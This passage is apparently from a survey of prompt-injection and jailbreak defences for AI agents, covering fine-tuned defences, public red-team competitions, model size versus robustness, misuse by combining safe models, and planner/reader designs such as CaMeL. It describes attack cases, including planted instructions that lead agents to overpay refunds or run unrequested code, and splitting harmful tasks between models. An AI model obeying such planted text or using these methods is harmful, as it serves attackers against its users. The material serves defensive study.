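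The method also requires a base model that the developer can train. *ResumeShield* (2026), a study of prompt injection in software that screens job applicants, makes this point about fine-tuning defences in general. Piet and colleagues warned in 2023 that AI companies tended to offer only instruction-tuned models.

A greater restriction is that the task must stay the same. In the email assistant described at the start, a Jatmo model could fill in the form for each incoming message, because that job never changes. It could not serve as the whole assistant, because the owner might ask for a summary and then a calendar change. An agent that chooses among tools has to interpret each new request, which is the ability Jatmo is designed to remove. Jatmo is therefore unsuitable for chatbots and most agents, and it is not intended as a defence against jailbreaks.

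### Harmful output from a model that keeps to its task

An attacker can influence a model's answer by lying, even if the model never obeys planted instructions. For example, a competitor can post a false review saying that a blender caught fire. The review contains no instructions, but an accurate summary of the reviews may still repeat the false claim.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks of this kind on five general models working as agents. In one case, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The order record allows a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence cites a made-up policy that adds $175 for repairs. The agent still does its assigned job, but pays too much. A defence that detects and removes injected text cut the success rate to 2.4% for attacks that directly stated the attacker's goal, but attacks that made a false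 claim about the current facts still succeeded 12.1% of the time.

These tests did not include a Jatmo model, but nothing in Jatmo's training procedure trains a model to judge which document to rely on. Restricting the form of the answer does not solve the problem either. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Risks of Jev* that attackers could steer a model that can only pick an option, answer yes or no, or give a score.

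The damage depends on how the output is used. A false summary on a shopping page misleads customers, while a false refund amount costs money immediately if another program pays it without checking. In one of Piet and colleagues' examples, an instruction hidden in computer code tells the model to reply with a command that gives the attacker administrator rights. The command does nothing as a line of documentation, but it could give the attacker control of the computer if another program ran it. Jatmo makes such a reply less likely but doesn't limit the damage it can do. Limiting the damage requires restricting the program that acts on the output.

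### Training a general model to ignore injections

Four of Jatmo's designers later developed a more flexible approach. *StruQ*, by Chen, Piet and colleagues, keeps a general model but puts the prompt and the data in separate, marked channels. Developers then train the model to follow only the instructions in the prompt.

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version. In one training example, the prompt asks for a recipe for a named dish, and the data reads "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?" Training raises the probability of an omelette recipe relative to an answer about yoga.

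When the planted question always came last, the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even if it was the user's own request. Putting about half of the planted questions first raised the share of ordinary tool-using tasks the model completed from 15.5% to 84.5%. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports similar shortcuts in other fine-tuned defences, which rejected harmless prompts that contained strings common in attacks.

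Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, made two further changes. They trained on stronger attacks, choosing the best of 240 attempts for each example. They also changed the behaviour that training tries to preserve. Meta-SecAlign's training keeps the model fairly close to the original model's responses to attacked inputs, which are insecure. SecPO instead aims for

new model's response to (prompt + data + injection) ≈ original model's response to (prompt + data)

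The table compares the two methods on Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. AgentDojo and DTaP are collections of simulated tasks for AI agents.

| Test | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks that succeeded | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, tasks beaten within 800 adaptive attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP, fixed attacks that succeeded | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
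| AgentDojo, tasks completed without an attack | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

Meta-SecAlign stopped almost all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but gave hardly any protection once the attacker could adapt. Jatmo's 2023 results also came mostly from fixed attacks, and neither Jatmo study gave an attacker hundreds of attempts to adapt to one task. Jatmo's low attack success rates are therefore weak evidence that it would resist a determined attacker.

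SecPO did about as well as OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5. The same attack succeeded on seven of the 80 test tasks against SecPO and on nine (11.3%) against GPT-5.5. A developer can therefore get strong resistance to injection from one general model that still chooses tools and handles new requests. This weakens the case for Jatmo, except perhaps for fixed tasks at such high volume that even a 27-billion-parameter model costs too much.

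The SecPO researchers do not consider prompt injection solved. Their method assumes that the system correctly labels which text is untrusted, and they tested it mainly with the model's step-by-step reasoning turned off. The attacks that still worked often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. In one, a project's instruction file included the claim that the tests would pass only if the agent also created and ran a program that computed digital fingerprints of data with MD5, a weak method. The agent did this as well as the repair the user had asked for.

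## Whether smaller models are harder to attack or less useful to an attacker

Replacing a large model with a small one could improve security if the small model is harder to attack, or if an attacker who compromises it can do less with it. Jatmo's single-task models resisted prompt injection better than GPT-3.5 did, but they differed from it in both size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

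### Two public competitions

The largest tests of many models at once are competitions that pay members of the public to attack them. Gray Swan ran one in March and April 2025 with UK AISI and several AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

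More capable models tended to be somewhat harder to attack, but there were many exceptions. GPT-4.5 is about ten times larger than GPT-4o and scores higher on tests of ability, but it was not proportionally harder to attack. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but very different attack success rates.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a second competition, which covered only prompt injection. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply showed no sign of it. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

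Opus had the lowest rate but still failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. However, unlike most real attackers, participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger.

Attacks tended to succeed less often on models that scored higher on graduate-level science questions, with a correlation of −0.31. With only 13 models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. Even if it is real, ability would account for only about a tenth of the variation in attack success between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

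Among Anthropic's models, the smaller ones were easier to attack. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, 1.0% against the mid-range Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, the smallest. The true gap may be wider, because only Haiku ran with step-by-step reasoning turned on. When Dziemian and colleagues later tried previously successful attacks on Kimi K2, 35% worked without reasoning and 30% with it. Among Amazon's models, the smaller Nova 2 Lite was more robust than Nova 1 Premier, but it was also newer and more capable.

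### Attacks on robust models also work on weaker ones

After the competition, the organisers ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model to measure transfer.

| Model the attacks first defeated | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | More than 10% on every model |
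| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that defeated the most robust model worked on each of the other models about half the time or more, while attacks that defeated a vulnerable model rarely worked on a robust one. The same pattern appeared in the 2025 competition, where related models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also shared weaknesses.

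A vulnerable model is not necessarily a small one. Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable in the table, has 235 billion parameters.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack must exploit something basic about how models follow instructions to overcome strong safety training, and that many models share such weaknesses. One template worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios with only small changes. The transfer figures may be somewhat high, because participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another. The figures for Opus come from only 44 attacks.

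In a pool of robust and vulnerable models, the effect of this pattern depends on how many models an attacker has to fool. Suppose a system acts only when two models both obey a planted instruction, and that 0.5% of attempts fool one and 8.5% fool the other. If their failures were independent, 0.04% of attempts would fool both. But if 44% to 81% of the attacks that fool the robust model also fool the vulnerable one, the joint rate is 0.22% to 0.41%. The vulnerable model then stops only 19% to 56% of the attacks that fool the robust one, compared with more than 90% if their failures were independent.

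The two-layer formula gives a correlation ρ of only 0.09 to 0.18 in this example, but ρ cannot exceed about 0.23 when the failure rates are this unequal. These figures are rough because nobody in the competition attacked pairs of models.

In a majority vote, an attack designed for Qwen3 VL could also fool enough of the other vulnerable models to outvote Opus, the robust model, without fooling Opus itself. If fooling any one model is enough, as in the routed pools described earlier, the risk depends on the most vulnerable model.

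Developers who test whether attacks transfer between models in a pool therefore need to start with attacks on the most robust model. Attacks designed for Opus would reveal weaknesses it shares with Qwen3 VL. Nearly all attacks designed for Qwen3 VL would fail on Opus, so testing only those would make the two models' weaknesses seem unrelated.

### Why comparisons of size are hard to interpret

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents on 40 long computing tasks, with malicious instructions planted in files, program output and other material the agents might read. Small commercial models had some of the lowest and highest attack success rates. Attacks succeeded 8.4% of the time against GPT-5-Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, but 41.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the highest rate of any model tested. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%,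 but a spending limit cut many of its runs short, so this result is not evidence of robustness.

Models from different companies differ in training data, safety training and design as well as size. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models* (Sarabamoun, 2025) reports that attacks that disguise text with unusual characters or encodings succeeded 18.5% of the time against OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS and 85.5% of the time against a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. The difference could come from size, OpenAI's training, or both.

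Comparing models with the same brand name does not always solve this problem. In the same study, success rates for DeepSeek's R1 models were 78.0% at 7 billion parameters, 40.0% at 8 billion, 78.5% at 14 billion and 64.0% at 32 billion. DeepSeek made its smaller R1 models by training other companies' models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, to imitate its large one, so the results may reflect differences between those original models.

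Small samples also make the comparison harder. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 jailbreak prompts to each of seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models tended to give fewer harmful answers (rank correlation −0.64), but with only seven models this could be chance (p = 0.12), so the result does not settle whether size helps. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had the highest rate of harmful answers, 62.0%, and a Llama model of almost the same size had the lowest, 17.2%.

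The scores are also provisional. Phi-4, one of the seven models tested, judged the answers, and the researchers had not yet checked its judgments against human ones. Most of the answers it counted as harmful were only partly harmful. An alternative judge that looked for refusal phrases gave one Llama model a score of 40.8% instead of 18.4%, partly because it missed refusals written with curly apostrophes.

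In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tried three prompt injections on five models controlling a simulated robot. All three worked every time on the smallest model, which has about 4 billion parameters, and on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters always resisted one of the three. Dorzhiev concludes that size does not predict robustness, but acknowledges that the models also differed in family, safety training and the company running them.

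### Comparing models within one family

A fairer test compares models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way. *INFUSE* includes four such pairs, although the two Llama models come from slightly different releases.

| Smaller and larger model | Attacks that succeeded | Users' tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3 and 8 billion parameters | 29.9% and 22.0% | 13.8% and 36.1% |
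| Gemma 3, 12 and 27 billion | 18.7% and 13.8% | 47.1% and 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 and 32 billion | 20.9% and 25.7% | 62.9% and 63.1% |
| GPT-5-Nano and GPT-5 | 8.4% and 26.3% | 63.3% and 94.3% |

The larger model was harder to attack in two of the four pairs and easier in the other two. GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a necessary step in the user's task, carried it out and then finished the job. A more thorough agent may therefore follow an attacker's instructions more thoroughly too. Models that normally took more steps to do a task were more vulnerable, but any one model's longer runs were no more likely than its shorter ones to end in a successful attack.

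Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) carried out the most controlled comparison in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They used ten sizes of Pythia, a family of open models that differ in little except size, and several sizes of Qwen2.5. They fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples of a classification task, such as detecting spam, then searched for strings that would change its answers. They counted only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, so the smaller models' ordinary mistakes did not affect the result.

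Larger models were not consistently harder to attack. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. When the models had to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

The results were different for versions of Qwen2.5 that the developer had trained to refuse harmful requests. Among these, each larger model resisted attacks better than the one below it. Howe and colleagues also trained their classifiers on successful attacks. On several tasks, five rounds of this training reduced attack success from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but each round took so much more compute that the total was higher.

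This result is relevant to small guard classifiers because developers train them in a similar way. A small guard can reach a given level of robustness against known attacks with less compute than a large one. But when the researchers moved the attack string from the end of the input to a point 90% of the way through, only the larger models kept most of their robustness. No model performed well when the string came at the beginning. At every model size, if the defender doubled the compute used for defensive training, an attacker could cancel out the gain by less than doubling their own.

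How much size helps also depends on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 using 200 harmful requests and up to ten steps per attack. One attack uses the model's gradients to search for an effective string, and another wraps the request in ready-made templates. The paper measured an attack's effort as the number of arithmetic operations needed to reach a 50% success rate.

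| Parameters | Gradient attack: success, cost in trillions of operations | Templates: success, cost in trillions of operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99%, 20 | 99%, 8 |
| 3 billion | 81%, 174 | 98%, 13 |
| 7 billion | 73%, 400 | 94%, 23 |

With the gradient attack, breaking the largest model took 20 times as much compute as breaking the smallest, but with templates it took only 2.8 times as much. Much of the 20-fold increase comes from running the target model at every step, since a model 14 times larger takes about 14 times as much compute to run. An attacker can avoid this by designing the attack strings on a small model. Strings designed on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on 15% of requests to a newer 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

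Training mattered more than size. The same study tested the templates on four versions of Tulu 3, all with 8 billion parameters, from successive stages of training. The templates succeeded on 100% of requests against the base model, 50% after training on example conversations, 67% after training on people's preferences, and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in a larger sample. It tested 59 models with up to 5 billion parameters, using 70 harmful questions and 12 methods, including asking directly. More than a third of the models answered over half of the questions when asked directly. Model size had almost no correlation with average attack success (0.11). But one 2-billion-parameter model answered 18.6% of the questions when asked directly before an extra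 stage of preference training, and 45.7% after it.

Some comparisons suggest that size mainly helps against simple requests. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the share of direct questions answered fell steadily, from 35.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 20.0% at 14 billion. But the 4-billion and 14-billion models were equally vulnerable on average across all 12 methods, at about 41%. Larger models were more vulnerable to two elaborate attacks, probably because they understood the prompts better.

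An earlier study, *Behind the Tip of Efficiency* (Yi, Cong and colleagues, 2025), found a clearer advantage for larger models under jailbreak attacks. It compared 13 models below 4 billion parameters with three of 7 or 8 billion, so the two studies cover different model sizes as well as different attacks. Like the later study, it concluded that size was not the main factor, because three models with about a billion parameters differed greatly in how often they answered direct requests.

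None of these family comparisons supports a general claim that small models are harder to attack. Where size has a consistent effect among models with similar safety training, the larger model is usually harder to attack. A developer can still find a small model that resists attacks well, but only by testing.

### What an attacker gains from a weak model

A model cannot give an attacker knowledge or skill that it lacks. Wang and colleagues found that many jailbroken small models produced repetitive answers with little usable detail. On a repetition scale from 0 to 1, the worst model family scored 0.8, while two models with 12 and 14 billion parameters scored below 0.05. An attack success rate can therefore overstate the danger from a small model, because it counts a vague harmful answer the same as a detailed one.

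A small model can also seem to resist an attack because it isn't capable enough to follow it. The two MobiLlama models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, answered 53% and 64% of harmful questions when asked directly. An attack that leads up to the question over several messages succeeded only 1% and 9% of the time, because the models lost track of the conversation and gave irrelevant replies. This gives no real protection, since the attacker can ask directly, and a model that cannot follow a conversation is of limited use to its owner too.

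Using a smaller model helps less when the attacker wants the model's access instead of its knowledge. In *INFUSE*, the 3-billion-parameter Llama completed 13.8% of its users' tasks under attack, but the judge found that 29.9% of attacks on it succeeded. Automatic checks for concrete effects gave a narrower gap, 12.6% for users' tasks and 16.2% for attacks. Many of the users' tasks required a long series of correct steps, while an attack might need only one command, such as uploading a private key, so a model too weak to do its job can still carry out an attack.

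A small model's low ability limits the damage an attacker can do with it mainly when the harmful task is difficult. When the task is simple, the system's designers have to limit the damage by restricting the model's permissions.

### Combining models that are each safe

An attacker can also get around one model's limits by using another. A strong model may refuse a harmful task that it could do, while a weaker model may attempt the task but fail. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tests whether an attacker can complete such a task by using both models.

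The attacker splits a harmful task into a difficult part that is harmless by itself, which the strong model does, and an easy part that is harmful, which the weaker model does. The strong model receives only harmless requests, so the attacker does not have to jailbreak it.

The researchers first did this with 300 tasks that required working code with a deliberate security flaw. For comparison, they also had each model do the task alone, first as a whole and then divided into two parts. Dividing the task but using the same model for both parts shows whether any gain comes from dividing the work or from using different models. The table gives each model's better result from these two tests. The strong model was Claude 3 Opus for the code and the hacking scripts, and DALL-E 3 for the images.

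| Task | Weaker model | Weaker model alone | Strong model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate flaw | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Code with a deliberate flaw | Mistral, 7 billion | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Scripts for hacking | Mixtral 8x7B | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2% | 0% | 30% |

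For the hacking scripts, the weaker model wrote related but harmless problems, the strong model solved them, and the weaker model used the solutions as examples. A person did not have to work out how to divide each task. This helped less than the manual method did with code, but it still doubled Mixtral's success rate.

Combining models did not always help. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a success rate of only 4.0% on flawed code with help from Opus, so the weaker model still has to be capable enough for its part of the task. Success rates generally rose with the ability of either model.

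The evidence has some weaknesses. A language model wrote the coding and hacking tasks, and GPT-4 judged the results, because having security experts check 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. Jones and colleagues did not try hard to jailbreak the strong models, so a direct attack might have worked better on some tasks. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current models would do.

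A pool of models may be unsafe even if every member passes its own safety test. A weak model might pass because it lacks the skill for a harmful task and a strong one because it refuses, but the two could still complete the task together. This risk exists even if a product uses only one model, since an attacker can combine a commercial model with an open one on their own computer.

A guard classifier that checks only the strong model's conversations may also miss the attack, because both the requests and the answers are harmless. A guard that checks the weaker model's output is more likely to catch it, as long as that model runs inside the product. Blocking every harmless answer that might help an attacker would make the strong model useless, so Jones and colleagues recommend that developers test combinations of models and repeat the tests as other companies release new models.

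## Separating the model that reads untrusted text from the model that acts

An attacker who wants one simple action, such as uploading a file, can often get it from a weak model too. Developers can limit what an attacker gains by fooling a model if they give the power to act only to a model that never receives anything an attacker might have written. This does not make any model harder to fool.

### The dual-model pattern

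*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two models. The *planner*, which Willison calls the privileged model, takes the user's requests and can use tools, such as sending email or editing a calendar. The *reader*, which he calls the quarantined model, processes emails, web pages and other untrusted text. It has no tools, and Willison assumes it could "go rogue at any moment".

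An ordinary program, the *controller*, connects the two. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works as follows:

1. The planner instructs the controller to fetch the email. The controller stores it under the name VAR1 and gives the planner only that name.
2. The planner instructs the controller to have the reader summarise VAR1.
3. The controller sends the email to the reader, stores the summary as VAR2 and tells the planner that it is ready.
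4. The planner instructs the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

The planner directs the whole job without receiving a word of the email or the summary.

Suppose the email contains an instruction to forward all password-reset messages to a stranger. That instruction might cause the reader to end its summary with "The user also wants all password-reset messages forwarded to this address." If the controller passed that summary back to the planner, the planner could not reliably distinguish the sentence from a real request, and it has the tools to carry out the request. Under Willison's pattern, the sentence appears only on the user's screen.

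Willison allows one exception. If the reader has to choose from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice", the controller can safely pass on the answer after checking that it exactly matches an option on the list.

He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner removes the protection. The text on the screen can also deceive the user. For example, a planted instruction could make the reader encode private data as a string of characters and tell the user to paste it into a website to get a funny picture.

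### How CaMeL checks each step

The pattern has a more serious weakness, which is that an attacker can change the data the planner uses without changing its plan. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed this out in 2025 when they introduced an improved design called CaMeL, and Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner never sees the notes, so it relies on the reader to find the address. An attacker who can add text to the notes can make the reader return the attacker's address, and the planner then sends the document there.

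CaMeL's planner turns the request into a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. In simplified form, the program for this request might be:

```
notes   = find_meeting_notes()
address = reader("Find Bob's email address", notes)
name    = reader("Find the document Bob asked for", notes)
file    = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. It labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, and anything the program derives from that value inherits the labels. The address came from the notes, which outsiders may have written in, so the interpreter treats the address as untrusted too.

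Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against security policies. One policy might allow emails only to trusted recipients, and another might forbid sending private data to anyone who lacks permission to read it. If the address is unfamiliar, the interpreter can block the email or ask the user to approve it.

The table shows what an attacker who can edit the notes could do at each point.

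| Part of the program | What the attacker can change | What the interpreter can check |
|---|---|---|
| Order and choice of steps | Nothing, because the planner wrote the program before anyone opened the notes | Runs only the steps in the program |
| Bob's address | Can replace it with any address | Whether the recipient is trusted |
| Name of the document | Can replace it with the name of another document | Whether the recipient may read that document |

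The attacker can still make the assistant send Bob the wrong document, as long as Bob has permission to read it. If Bob is a customer, for instance, he might receive last year's price list. No policy about recipients would prevent this, because the user could have wanted every step.

CaMeL's labels can also miss some of the ways that data influences a value, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. Suppose a program sets the recipient to the user's accountant, then changes it to the user's lawyer only if the notes mention a lawsuit. If the notes don't mention one, the recipient stays the accountant and can keep its "trusted" label, even though it depended on what the notes said.

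### A general rule and six ways to apply it

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the general principle behind both designs, which is that once a model has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action. They describe six ways to do this.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Trigger a listed action, if the attacker writes the request |
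| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted data | Change the content of those actions |
| Map-reduce | A separate run of the model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
| Dual model | Willison's planner and reader | Change the text that the reader produces |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change values in the program, within its policies |
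| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence what the system looks up |

In one example of planning before reading, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a second recipient, but it can rewrite the whole body of the email. Writing the plan as a program does not prevent that rewrite either.

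Three of the six patterns (the action selector, planning before reading, and context minimisation) need only one model. All six limit where untrusted text can go or what can happen after a model has read it.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an AI agent uses tools for office work, banking, the messaging service Slack and travel booking. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals, each written as an instruction planted in text the agent will read. Pairing each goal with every task in the same setting, such as banking, gives 949 test cases.

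In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested CaMeL and several other defences on 15 open models. Most of the models have between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters, and the largest has 35 billion. The table shows averages across the 15 models. Progent is a defence in which the agent's own model writes rules for which tool calls to allow. CapLite is the researchers' own defence.

| System | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens per run |
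|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.4% | 50.2% | 16.66% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.85% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 0.14% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0% | 17,100 |

(CaMeL and CapLite seem to do slightly better under attack because the office tasks count for more in that column.)

With CaMeL, 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, compared with 2,322 without a defence. But it completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent when there was no attack, and used more than three times as many tokens. It used about 344,000 tokens for each task completed under attack, compared with 56,000 for the undefended agent. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than simple filters, because CaMeL's programs are longer than ordinary tool calls.

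Many of the tasks were lost because small models struggle to write working programs. For eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of CaMeL's cases ended without a program that would run, and for one model 68% did. These failures are safe, but they leave the task undone. Seventeen of the 20 successful attacks were on a single model with 2.6 billion parameters.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five commercial models on industrial maintenance tasks, dividing the work among several agents that each ran CaMeL. Task success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before any of the data had been read. An ordinary agent can take an extra step when it finds an unexpected result, but CaMeL can follow only the paths already in its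 program.

The same researchers also measured attacks on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. With CaMeL, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%, and the rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. The remaining attacks all succeeded because one agent had copied text from an untrusted source into its instructions to another, which is the mistake Willison warned against.

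These tests used none of CaMeL's security policies, so almost all of the protection came from fixing the program in advance. This suggests that most AgentDojo attacks depend on getting the agent to take an extra step. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about attacks that corrupt the data without changing the planned steps, which are the attacks CaMeL's labels and policies are meant to stop.

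Its standard attacks are also too weak to test the best current models. None succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, although the SecPO researchers' adaptive attack sometimes did. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests ten defences on five models, using an automated attacker that rewrites its injections after learning which ones worked. One filter, PIGuard, stopped every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models.

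Training a model to ignore injections, as SecPO does, reduces its usefulness much less, but some adaptive attacks still succeed. This risk may be acceptable for an assistant that drafts replies, but probably not for one that can make payments. Willison argues that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

### Two models, or the limits between them

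CaMeL works even when the same model is both planner and reader. Xu et al. and Peters-Gill et al. each ran one model separately for the two roles, with different inputs and permissions, and attack success was still close to zero. The protection therefore cannot come from two models having different weaknesses, as it is supposed to in an ensemble.

Using a second, smaller model as the reader has other advantages. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a small model may be good enough and would cost less to run. It could also run on the user's own computer, in which case the company that supplies the planner would receive the user's requests but not the contents of their email.

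Xu and colleagues tested more directly where the protection comes from by removing parts of CapLite one at a time. CapLite uses one small model for every role. The planner sees only the user's request and commits to a list of *writes*, actions that change something, such as sending a message or making a payment. The reader can then look things up but cannot add to the list. Before each write, ordinary code checks that the user's request contains the recipient, the amount and anything else that determines whom or what the action affects. In the example above, the request does not include Bob's address, so CapLite would ask the user to confirm it.

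Xu and colleagues tested versions of CapLite on eight models, with 7,432 attacks on each version. None succeeded against the full system. Without the code that checks each write, 106 succeeded, including at least one on every model. When the planner could add writes after reading untrusted data, 53 succeeded even though the checks remained in place. For example, an attacker could have the agent make a second payment to someone the user had named. Every version used the same models, so the difference came from the limits on them.

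Removing the checks also raised the share of tasks completed when there was no attack by 5.6 percentage points, which is a measure of how much the checks reduce the agent's usefulness. The zero excludes 20 of the 949 test cases, in which the attacker only wanted a particular sentence in the agent's final answer, because CapLite does not try to prevent that.

Security also depends on whether a model writes the limits. Progent's model writes its own rules from the user's request and updates them after each tool call, and a bad rule can let an attack through. Attacks succeeded on 14 of the 15 models, and larger models did not write safer rules. Within Alibaba's Qwen3 family, attack success under Progent rose from 3.0% on the smallest model to 14.2% on the largest. CaMeL's planner also affects security through the program it writes, but a bad program usually fails to run.

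### A proven limit and a measured one

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, separates the part of such a system that researchers can verify by mathematical proof from the part they can only test. One unmodified model, a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, does all the reading and writing. A small program called the monitor decides what job the model is doing and whether the system may act.

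The monitor ranks each input by how it arrived. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web pages. Two rules then do most of the work:

trust of a result = lowest trust among its inputs

action allowed only if trust of the inputs that control it ≥ a set threshold

Suppose the four trust levels are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a payment requires at least 3. A summary that draws on the user's request and a web page has a trust level of 1. The summary cannot authorise a payment, however convincing its wording, because the monitor checks only the level.

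Because the number of levels is limited, Shkolnikov could check every combination up to a certain number of inputs. None of the 8,729 combinations let a less trusted input change the job or authorise an action. Adding inputs cannot raise the trust level of a result, so the conclusion holds for any number of them. The proof assumes that the system labels each input correctly and that nobody has tampered with the monitor, but it holds even if an attacker completely controls the model.

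The proof does not cover what the model writes. To protect the text, the model first reduces each less trusted input to plain facts, then answers from the cleaned versions, each labelled with its source. This raised the share of injections that the answer resisted from 27% to 94%, but slightly reduced quality on ordinary tasks. Against attackers who adapted to the defence, the figure was 87%, based on 30 scenarios for each type of attacker. In one failure, the system wrote a haiku instead of summarising the relationship between two characters.

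The two results correspond to the two benefits developers hope to get from using several models. The cleaning step makes an injection less likely to succeed, though an adaptive attacker can weaken this protection. The monitor limits what a successful injection can do, regardless of how the injection is worded. Neither requires a second model, although the cleaning step needs an extra run of the model for each type of less trusted input.

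### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

Some requests cannot be planned in advance. A user might ask an assistant to do everything on a to-do list posted on a web page. The planner needs the list's contents to write the program, but the list is untrusted text.

Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user lets outside text determine what the agent does. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, standard attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, and 63.9% and 43.3% of the time for the two more precise types of request. The most open requests are therefore the most dangerous for an ordinary agent, and they are also the hardest to handle for a planner that cannot read the outside text.

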